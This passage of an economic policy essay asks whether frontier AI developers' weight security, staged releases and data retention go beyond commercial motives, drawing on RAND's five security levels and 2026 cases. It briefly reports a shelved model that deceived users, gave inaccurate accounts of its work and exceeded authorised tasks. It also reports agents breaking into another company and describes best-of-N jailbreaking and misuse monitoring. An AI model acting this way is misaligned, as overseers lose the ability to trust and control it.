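The 37% figure is a ceiling, so a firm that spends 37% of its expected loss isn't necessarily spending the right amount. The ceiling also depends on the shape of p(z), and *Investing in Cybersecurity* cites papers by Willemson and Hausken that demonstrate exceptions.

Security that works only when complete is one possible exception. Suppose a sealed computing environment costs $300 million a year and removes nearly all of a $400 million expected loss, while a half-built one removes none of it. The firm should buy the whole environment, even though it costs 75% of the expected loss. Protecting weights can work this way, because guarding one copy heavily does little good if a thief can steal another. Thiergart said in 2025 that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

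The model also helps explain why companies may neglect the most dangerous thieves. A firm may do best to spend less on protecting a highly vulnerable asset than a moderately vulnerable one if money does little to reduce the higher risk. Suppose another $100 million would cut a foreign intelligence service's chance of success from 90% to 88%. If the developer has $4 billion at stake, the spending reduces its expected loss by only $80 million, so it should refuse. If the full $36 billion is counted, the same spending reduces the expected loss by $720 million.

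The basic model also leaves out the possibility that attackers switch targets. If one company improves its security, a thief who wants any leading AI model may steal from a rival instead. The first company then gains much more than the public does. A joint pledge could prevent some of this switching by raising security at every likely target.

### RAND's five levels

To make "good security" more specific, RAND consulted more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The methods include bribery, armed break-ins and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. RAND then defined five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it should probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

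| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Software that makes weights hard to copy, several people's approval for sensitive access |
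| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on data leaving the system, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, formally verified hardware |

The hardware limit on data transfer at SL4 works because the weights are very large, with frontier models already taking up terabytes in 2024. A thief copying two terabytes through a connection capped at one megabyte a second would need about 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. But the experts disagreed sharply about these caps. Some thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm it without stopping thieves.

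RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, in case an attacker knows of a flaw that nobody else has discovered. In 2024 it judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

Two later projects address that problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres that aims to preserve productivity. Nevo, who led RAND's work on the five levels, proposes a national effort to reach the top level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A company that pledged to reach SL5 on its own would be promising something partly outside its control.

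### Where commercial spending probably stops

Commercial motives would probably lead a developer to reach about SL3. Attackers at that level include industrial spies and disloyal employees, the people most likely to pass a company's secrets to a competitor. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Several of RAND's experts said that many organisations, including ones that don't develop frontier models, already used many of the listed measures, especially at the lower levels. A pledge to reach SL1 or SL2 would therefore probably fail the peer-practice test.

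At SL4 and above, the measures become harder to justify commercially. RAND says they sacrifice significantly more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do. At SL4, a company must put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals, and at SL5 its engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault in a live service. A company concerned only with profit would weigh the cost of the fault against the risk of theft, and would often let them connect the device.

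Lost working time could cost more than the equipment. Thiergart says that restricting information as strictly as US government programmes usually do would make AI companies prohibitively less productive. For a hypothetical developer that employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each a year, new access rules that waste a tenth of their time would cost $100 million a year. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that much was unnecessary or unworkable.

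In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. He thought a few might have started on SL4, while some were much less secure. The leading American developers had been under the White House pledge for nearly two years by then. If most had got no further than this with the pledge, commercial reasons alone would probably not have taken them further.

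This is informal evidence from someone who works to improve AI security and may be inclined to stress the shortfall. It is also old for a fast-moving industry. The baseline has probably risen since, because the companies are worth much more and AI has made it easier to find flaws in software. But Thiergart also suggested rewarding developers that reach SL4 or SL5 with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations, which would hardly be necessary if those levels paid for themselves.

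It is less clear how much a pledge to reach SL4 would achieve. Some of RAND's experts thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, in which case commercial motives might already provide enough security. Others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They could still value SL4, because it is meant for the ordinary operations that states carry out much more often.

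### Anthropic's 18,000 fixes

Companies publish little about weight security, which helps explain their low scores for it in the survey by Wang and colleagues. Anthropic, however, gave an unusually detailed account in an essay by Amodei on 30 November 2026. The company had set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It was also using Claude to help replace outside software with its own, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It postponed training its next model to make time for this work.

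The 18,000 fixes are very weak evidence of additionality. Amodei said the number was representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, Anthropic earns no special credit for it under the peer-practice test. The count also depends on how hard a company looks, how many flaws it started with, and whether it counts a trivial fault the same as a serious one, so a careless company that finally cleans up its systems can report more fixes than a company that was always careful.

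AI tools also make security cheaper, which raises the level of security a company would choose for commercial reasons alone. Suppose finding and fixing a flaw used to cost $5,000 and now costs $500. A firm that once ignored flaws with an expected cost below $5,000 will now fix any with an expected cost above $500, even without a pledge. Attackers can use similar tools, which gives the firm another reason to fix flaws quickly. Many of these fixes also protect customer data and keep the service running, which the company wants anyway.

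The restricted clusters are better evidence because they probably make research less convenient and are aimed specifically at theft. But Anthropic said the clusters would also protect its underlying technology, and it planned to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, the techniques it uses to build models. A rival could use those techniques in its next model without visible copying. They are also harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that they exist in documents, code and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can give some of them away. RAND lists 44 ways to steal them. A company therefore has a strong commercial reason to seal off its research even if it doesn't care whether stolen weights are misused.

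The timing doesn't show why Anthropic made the decision either. Amodei said that no security incident prompted it and that Anthropic was holding itself to a higher standard. But the company had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier, and in September it had joined other developers in a White House agreement on self-regulation. Any of its founders' beliefs, its new investors or its promises could have led to the same clusters.

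Retired models would provide a more useful test. Once a developer stops selling a model, the theft of its weights costs the company little, though the model may still help with cyberattacks or weapons. If the developer protects those weights as strictly as the ones it sells, it is probably going beyond the commercial baseline. If it moves them to cheaper and less secure storage, its security spending is mainly protecting revenue. The test is imperfect because an old model can still reveal valuable techniques, but an outside auditor could carry it out and publish the result without describing the defences.

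### Developers who publish their weights

Some developers, including Meta, Mistral and several Chinese companies, have published the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. RAND leaves such models out of its analysis because there is no value in guarding copies of something the public already has. The White House commitment covers only unreleased weights, so a signatory can end its duty to protect a model's weights by publishing them.

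The peer-practice test should exclude developers that publish their weights, because they have no reason to guard those weights after release. Including them can change the result. Suppose there are ten frontier developers, four of which publish their weights, and two of the other six have reached SL4. Counting all ten gives a share of 20%, which is below the highest threshold that the UN's Article 6.4 rules allow, so SL4 would look uncommon. Counting only the six gives 33%, which would make SL4 common practice.

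A developer that publishes its weights may still have reasons to secure them. A theft before release could deprive it of the chance to test the model or decide against publishing it. Thiergart also warns of sabotage, in which an attacker secretly alters a model or its training data. Sabotage would harm customers, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent it whether or not it publishes the weights.

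For these companies, a promise not to publish a sufficiently dangerous model would be a closer equivalent to a security pledge. Publication is very hard to reverse, though legal demands to take down copies may work better for large models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that developers are less able to monitor misuse when a model's weights are published than when customers can reach it only through the developer's own service.

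Protecting a model's weights from theft prevents little harm if another company has published an equally capable model that anyone can download. A pledge to protect weights therefore benefits the public most while the model is well ahead of anything freely available. If an equally dangerous free model appears six months later, the pledge has mainly prevented the harm a thief could have done in those six months.

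## Staged and restricted release

A developer can't take back weights it has published, so a company with doubts about a model may publish a weaker version first. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also limit the model, or one of its functions, to a few customers, or withdraw the model. All of these restrictions seem costly, because a company earns nothing from people who can't use its model.

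But firms also launch products in stages for commercial reasons. They may lack the servers to supply everyone, want to charge selected buyers more, or want the publicity that scarcity attracts. Caution may help them avoid lawsuits or trouble with a government. If any of these reasons alone would have led the company to restrict the release, the restriction belongs in the commercial baseline, even if managers sincerely worried about safety too.

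### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about what a company withholds and when it stops.

| Explanation | What the company withholds | When it widens access |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The dangerous function, from anyone it can't vet | When a safeguard passes a test |
| Scarce computing capacity | The whole model, mainly from those who pay least | When it adds servers or cuts running costs |
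| Higher prices | Functions that a few buyers value highly | When those buyers have paid, or a rival undercuts it |
| Publicity | Something cheap to withhold | When the attention fades |
| Fear of lawsuits | Functions whose harm a victim could trace to it | When contracts or insurance cover the risk |
| Government pressure | Whatever officials object to | When officials are satisfied |

Timing is the easiest of these to check, but it can mislead if servers arrive in the same week that the model passes a safety test, since either could explain the release. It therefore helps to check whether the company named its condition for release beforehand. If a company says in March "we will open access when outside testers fail to break the safeguard in 200 hours", others can tell if it opens access before meeting that condition. A company that explains its decision only afterwards can choose a reason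 that fits almost any date.

An analyst should also ask whether customers would have paid for what the company withheld. If a competitor sells a similar model without restrictions, holding back loses the company more sales but also prevents less harm, since a criminal can use the competitor's model. A company far ahead of its competitors loses fewer sales by waiting.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. It published a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full version with 1.5 billion. OpenAI said in its announcement that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

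Most commercial explanations fit OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 badly. OpenAI sold no language model at the time, so it had no customers to favour or overcharge. People who downloaded GPT-2 ran it on their own computers, so OpenAI didn't need computing capacity to serve them. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at Nvidia and the California Institute of Technology, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its work harder to reproduce. OpenAI had called the decision an experiment in its announcement and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

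The order of events supports OpenAI's account. Its Charter, published ten months before GPT-2, said that safety and security concerns would probably lead the company to publish less. With GPT-2, OpenAI acted in line with that general promise, at no obvious profit.

OpenAI said in advance that it would discuss the strategy again in six months, but it set no condition for releasing the full model. It did collect evidence before the last stage. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts, and the full model's texts scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already available. OpenAI also reported a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But it hadn't said in February what score would be good enough for release.

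By November the restriction also offered less protection, because two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August. The restriction lost OpenAI no revenue, since it gave the weights away at every stage, but it hurt the company's standing among researchers who wanted the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much more money at stake in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. It said the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The first users included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which would use it to fix their own systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic did not plan to sell this version widely. It wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it sold models of this class widely, and it planned to try the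 safeguards first on a less capable model.

Anthropic named that condition in advance but attached no number to it. Limited capacity could also explain the restriction, since a draft announcement that leaked in March described the model as expensive to run.

Price could also help show whether a company restricted a release for commercial reasons. Anthropic offered participants $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That is two and a half times what Anthropic charges for Claude Fable 5, a later model priced at $10 and $50 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). A company exploiting scarcity would charge more, but so would a company whose model cost more to run. An analyst would need Anthropic's cost per token to tell which explains the higher price.

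One part of the cost is the sales Anthropic gave up by providing free usage, roughly $100 million at most. The loss would be that high only if every participant would otherwise have bought the same amount at full price, and many would have bought less. Free usage is also a common way to win customers.

Critics have mostly argued that such restrictions are publicity. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* says that AI companies have been advertising the danger of their own products since GPT-2 in 2019. But it also reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

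If that is right, the delay was expensive, because a developer can charge for a lead only while it lasts. It would also mean that no rival was selling anything comparable for much of the delay, so the restriction did prevent most people from getting the capability. But the estimate is Amodei's own, and he made it in the month Anthropic filed its prospectus. No published sales figures show what four months of general access would have earned.

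Government pressure probably did not start the delay. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says the model's capabilities prompted regulatory scrutiny, and that the Pentagon affirmed a ban on Mythos in September. According to Amodei's dates, the delay began in February, two months before Anthropic announced the model, though Anthropic may have expected trouble from officials. His dates don't explain why the delay ended in June. The safeguards may have been ready, or the model may have become cheaper to run.

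Anthropic has continued to restrict some of its models. Tech Trenches reports that it released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. By the end of the month, however, it had postponed the general release of other frontier models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, their release depends on the systems that detect and prevent misuse meeting a higher standard. Anthropic also keeps data from customers of Mythos-class models to help detect misuse.

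Amodei explained the decision in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that AI's risks depend partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him as saying that the setbacks had led to "costly delays". Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough, and that the products it needed to sell that quarter came out on time.

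Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the news broke, according to Tech Trenches, although index funds had to buy the stock that day regardless of the essay. The essay also announced a delay in training, so we can't tell from the price how investors viewed the restriction alone.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but argues that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances leave it little choice in ways that aren't obvious from outside. For Mythos, the delay from February to June is the best candidate for a real sacrifice, because the company had a product it could have sold to many more buyers.

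### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI put two restrictions on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and they need separate explanations. The limit on who could use the model lasted a few days, while the limit on what most users could do with it lasted much longer.

A month earlier, on 7 August, OpenAI had said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if, for example, it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on them. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met this standard. In tests against a hardened web browser, the model found unknown flaws and combined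 them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser.

OpenAI began releasing the model two days later to a limited set of organisations, including members of Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity customers. It promised paying ChatGPT users access within days. Semafor explains this order as a safety measure that gave businesses time to fix vulnerabilities.

Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that customers on the Business plan and the $100 and $200 Pro plans began to get access the next day. One day was too little time to repair the world's software, and OpenAI reported no new safety test between the two dates.

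Capacity explains this first restriction better, and OpenAI partly said so. A spokesperson said the limited start would let the company expand its computing capacity because Astra is "a very large model" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). OpenAI also rationed the model by price, giving free users no access. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* lists OpenAI's estimates of 5 to 45 messages in five hours for Plus subscribers and 100 to 900 for those on the $200 plan.

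OpenAI then treated the wait as a customer service failure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to paying customers, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI compensated them with one reset of their usage allowance for each day they waited. A company waiting for a safeguard to pass testing would have had less reason to apologise. 9to5Mac points out that GPT-5.6 also went first to a similar group.

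Safety measures can create a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever outside customers use it with tools, "with significant compute cost". If monitoring took 10% of the available computing power, OpenAI could serve roughly 10% fewer requests. OpenAI hasn't published the actual share, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shortage came from safety work.

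The limit on cyber functions is much harder to explain by limited computing capacity. Refusing to write an attack saves little computing power if the customer spends the same allowance on something else. OpenAI applied the refusals to every ordinary subscriber, including those who paid most. Forlini reports that even the version for Daybreak customers would not develop exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack, though it would help with common defensive tasks. Only a small group of "alpha testers" received all the cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reports that this group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

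Customers wanted the withheld function. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers object to the limits on Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for defenders. They say the limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can take a model with published weights and remove its safeguards. Their complaint is evidence that the restriction cost OpenAI sales, but it also raises doubt about how much harm the restriction prevents.

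NATO, the Western military alliance, has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in its work with OpenAI's cybersecurity models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. That figure can be used to estimate what one large customer might be worth. OpenAI doesn't give the price, so the estimate below assumes Astra's standard rates of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

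| Assumed share of output | Input | Output | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.0 million | $0 | $3.0 million |
| 10% | $2.7 million | $1.5 million | $4.2 million |
| 50% | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $9.0 million |

At a 10% output share, turning away ten customers of this size for two months would cost OpenAI $84 million in sales. The true amount could be far lower. The 300 billion tokens are a peak and may include repeated text, which developers usually charge less for. Few organisations would use as much as NATO, and some customers will buy later or buy ordinary Astra in the meantime.

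Higher prices remain a possible motive, because OpenAI sells cybersecurity as a separate business. On 5 November it announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, and invited customers to apply through Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The Vanguard USA reports that the model went first to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for simulated attacks, and that OpenAI says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. By mid-November OpenAI was also offering agents that attack a customer's own web application and check whether a repair works, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Selling these agents lets the company earn money from a dangerous function without giving customers full control of it.

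However, OpenAI asks customers to apply and added identity checks for GPT-6 Cyber, whereas a company that cared only about price would sell to anyone who could pay. It is also offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, though credits can be a sales promotion as well as a gift. In April 2026, OpenAI set out a plan to give trusted defenders better tools, so it had the idea of sorting users by trust before Astra.

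A company that fears lawsuits would behave almost the same way as one concerned about safety. If it sold an attack tool to an anonymous criminal, it would be an obvious defendant, and vetting customers would help it in court. An analyst could separate the two motives by looking at how OpenAI treats harm that victims would struggle to trace to it, such as the theft of a password list that might circulate for years before anyone used it. If OpenAI blocks help with this kind of theft as firmly as help with conspicuous attacks, liability is a weaker explanation for its restrictions.

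Government influence is even harder to measure. Forlini reports that before releasing Astra, OpenAI submitted it to the US government under a voluntary agreement whose details are secret. The company's president, Greg Brockman, called the arrangement a good partnership but declined to describe the process. Outsiders can't tell whether officials asked for the restrictions.

OpenAI partly met the test of naming a condition in advance. Its framework already required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, and OpenAI published some test results. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had not announced a pass mark, and it decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough. Its condition for giving more defenders the advanced functions was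 even vaguer. Fortune quotes the company as saying it would wait until it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

The framework still plausibly caused part of the delay before September. OpenAI said it had held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. But a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and any developer with customers would have tightened its controls after such a break-in to reassure them.

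### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in a similar way. On 30 September 2026 it offered the model to selected cybersecurity partners in its Fairwind programme, which vets organisations and restricts access to approved teams. Google said paying developers and Ultra subscribers would get access next but gave no date, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

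Two weeks later Google opened the model to developers, businesses and paying subscribers around the world. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* says Google kept testing the model during those two weeks. This testing may have been for safety, or it may have been the final checks that any software company makes. Neither the order in which customers got access nor the missing release date shows which test, if any, Argon had to pass.

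The price and the short period of exclusive access make some commercial explanations less likely. Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until the end of November, and planned to double both prices after that. A company badly short of servers would be unlikely to attract extra demand with a half-price offer. The Fairwind partners also can't have been paying for a long period of exclusive use, because theirs lasted only two weeks.

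Google had a strong reason to hurry. It had abandoned its planned Gemini 3.5 Pro in September, and The News' *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* describes Argon as an attempt to recover ground lost to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on one combined benchmark index at 60% of the cost per task. A long delay would have wasted that advantage, so competition may not have allowed a cautious release to take much longer than two weeks.

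As with Astra, the longer-lasting restriction is on the cyber functions. Google's Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders a version of Argon with specialised cybersecurity abilities that ordinary subscribers don't get. Google planned to admit hundreds of new members, which suggests that it is willing to supply many buyers once it knows who they are.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

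Both faults would have harmed customers as well as outsiders, so the commercial baseline already includes a strong reason to fix them.

OpenAI gave up an improved model while a rival was selling a new one. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the cancelled model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs alone. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days before the announcement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves "a trade-off", since a model that respects its limits must also keep working when a task becomes difficult.

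The loss was probably modest, though, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the cancelled model's base for later models. The lost revenue can't be estimated because no source gives the number of customers who would have paid more for the new version.

Digital Trends also mentions outside pressure. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. Releasing a model known to mislead users would have been reckless in those circumstances. OpenAI attributed the decision to its tests and said it was separate from a halt in training the week before. The tests and the outside pressure could both have mattered, and the public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI would have released the same model without that pressure.

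Publicity is a weak explanation, because companies don't usually promote themselves by saying that their next product deceives people, least of all just before a conference for the developers who buy their models. Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and did not give a passing score. OpenAI also gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

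Companies also drop models for reasons unrelated to safety. Google's decision in the same month to replace Gemini 3.5 Pro with Argon looks like ordinary product planning. The peer-practice test should therefore count only cancelled models that the developer could have sold at a profit, but outsiders seldom know which models those are.

### Ordinary launches and costly restrictions

Launches that reach paying customers within days are ordinary product practice, as are short previews for large businesses, which let a developer add servers and find faults before general release. A pledge to do either would add almost nothing to what companies already do. A promise to cancel models that lie to their users would usually add little, but it could matter when a company has no other new model to sell.

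If many customers want a function, offering it only to users the company can vet is more likely to cost money. The cost depends on how many respectable buyers the vetting excludes, and it falls if the company finds a safer way to sell the same function, as OpenAI is trying to do with its testing agents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all now reserve stronger cyber functions for approved users. An analyst studying OpenAI would find two peers doing this, too few for the practice to count as common under the CDM formula, but they are its closest competitors. If vetting becomes the industry's custom, courts may come to expect it.

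A developer gives up the most commercially when it holds back a finished model for months while competitors catch up. Mythos is the clearest example, if Amodei's account of the lost lead is accurate and Anthropic had enough servers to sell the model more widely. A developer could make its claim to have delayed a release for safety easier to check by publishing, before testing begins, its condition for release and the computing capacity it has set aside for the launch. If that capacity then sat idle until the safeguards were ready, a shortage of servers could not explain the delay.

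None of the developers promised to keep a restriction in place after a rival released a similar model without one. Keeping such a promise would cost a developer sales, and might prevent little harm once the rival's model was available. If several leading developers pledged to apply the same release condition, each would lose fewer sales and criminals would have fewer alternatives.

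## Keeping customers' data to detect misuse

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required business customers of its most capable models to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days so that it could look for misuse. The rule covered Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model that has extra safeguards and is generally available. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations the company already kept.

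The rule did change the terms for businesses with zero data retention, under which a developer deletes each prompt and answer after processing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that the rule overrode agreements customers had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. A business could keep zero retention only by using other Claude models.

This rule was a condition of sale, not a pledge, but it is still useful for the cost test. Anthropic said in writing that the rule could hurt its business, and outsiders could then see how customers and a rival reacted.

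### Attacks that no single request reveals

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. The use of stolen login details is also hard to spot, because each request the thief sends can look like ordinary work by the customer's staff.

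Suppose a filter gives every request a suspicion score. Innocent requests average 0, an attacker's requests average 0.5, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the filter raises an alarm at 3, it catches only 0.6% of the attacker's requests. A developer that keeps records can add up each customer's scores. Over n requests, the attacker's expected total is 0.5n, while the total's standard deviation is only √n, so the attacker stands out more as the number of requests increases. The table assumes that each customer sends 100 requests and that the scores vary independently.

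| Method | Attackers caught | Innocent customers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Check each request alone (alarm at 3) | 46% | 13% |
| Add up all 100 requests (alarm at 30) | 98% | 0.1% |

An attacker who sends only ten requests in each 30-day window can still avoid detection, because an equally strict alarm on the total catches 8% of such attackers per window. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data "for a meaningful period of time" but never explained why that should be 30 days.

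Attackers can also divide their requests among many accounts. Anthropic accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of relaying almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in ten days, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, which would attract little attention unless someone compared the accounts.

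### From the June rule to the November system

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic's 30-day rule takes effect |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its forecast of the commercial cost |
| 19 August | OpenAI reaffirms zero retention for its most capable models |
| 1 September | Anthropic announces a new system and offers some customers zero retention until it is ready |
| 23 November | Anthropic opens the new system as a public beta |

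Many regulated businesses accepted the security argument but said they couldn't use the models. They would have had to rewrite contracts and tell their own customers that Anthropic was holding data. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports.

Anthropic wrote that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", as quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* places the statement in the company's August risk report, which the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) dates to 14 August. The rule had been in force for two months by then, so Anthropic was acknowledging its unpopularity more than predicting it. The statement shows that Anthropic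 knew the rule put its business at risk and still kept it, at least for a few more weeks.

Five days later, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised that approved business customers could keep using its best models with zero retention. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. It previewed Private Safety Processing, which scans data automatically and reports the type of activity found to OpenAI without showing staff the conversation.

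Anthropic's answer was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Customers still have to keep their data for 30 days, but they can store it in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Metz reports that Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, makes occasional 15-minute scans for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer receives details of the conversations involved, while Anthropic receives an alert but can't open the conversations.

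### Lost sales that nobody has measured

Several organisations limited or avoided using Fable 5. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, Microsoft limited its employees' use of the model because of the retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that many businesses refused to use Fable 5 but gives no number, and Anthropic has published no estimate of the sales it lost.

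Counting all the planned spending of customers that refused Fable 5 as lost would overstate Anthropic's loss, because those customers could buy an older Claude model instead. Suppose 100 affected customers would each have spent $10 million a year on Fable 5. Sixty accept the rule, thirty spend half as much on an older Claude model, and ten move to OpenAI. The forty that refuse had planned to spend $400 million a year, but Anthropic loses $250 million a year, or about $58 million over the twelve weeks before it announced an exception.

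Comparing sales before and after September would not show how the retention policy affected them, because Anthropic changed other terms at the same time. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that this next version would cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. TechRadar's headlines also show that US government orders forced Anthropic to block access to Fable 5 for a time, which would have reduced sales regardless of its retention policy.

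The best evidence that the data-retention rule had a commercial cost is Anthropic's effort to replace it. An executive told CNBC that the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative, according to Asianet Newsable. More than 100 customers took part, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. These large buyers chose to take part, so they don't represent the whole market. But businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and the company probably wouldn't have put this much work into replacing a rule that cost it nothing.

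### How far Anthropic's rule differed from OpenAI's

OpenAI also keeps logs of customers' data to detect abuse, by default for up to 30 days. A business needs OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw it from a particular customer for particular models. In some of these cases, its staff may read conversations that its software has flagged.

Anthropic's rule therefore stood out because it allowed no exceptions. OpenAI would grant zero retention to an approved bank, but from June to September Anthropic would not do so for Fable 5. OpenAI already stored data for 30 days by default, so only this difference counts in favour of additionality in the peer-practice test.

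A proper count would also have to include the terms that Google, xAI and others offer, not just one rival's. The two companies' situations may also have differed that summer. OpenAI did not release GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, until September, so it may have had less to guard against before then. That explanation weakened in the autumn, when OpenAI still offered eligible customers zero retention on its most advanced models.

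### What the company gained from keeping the data

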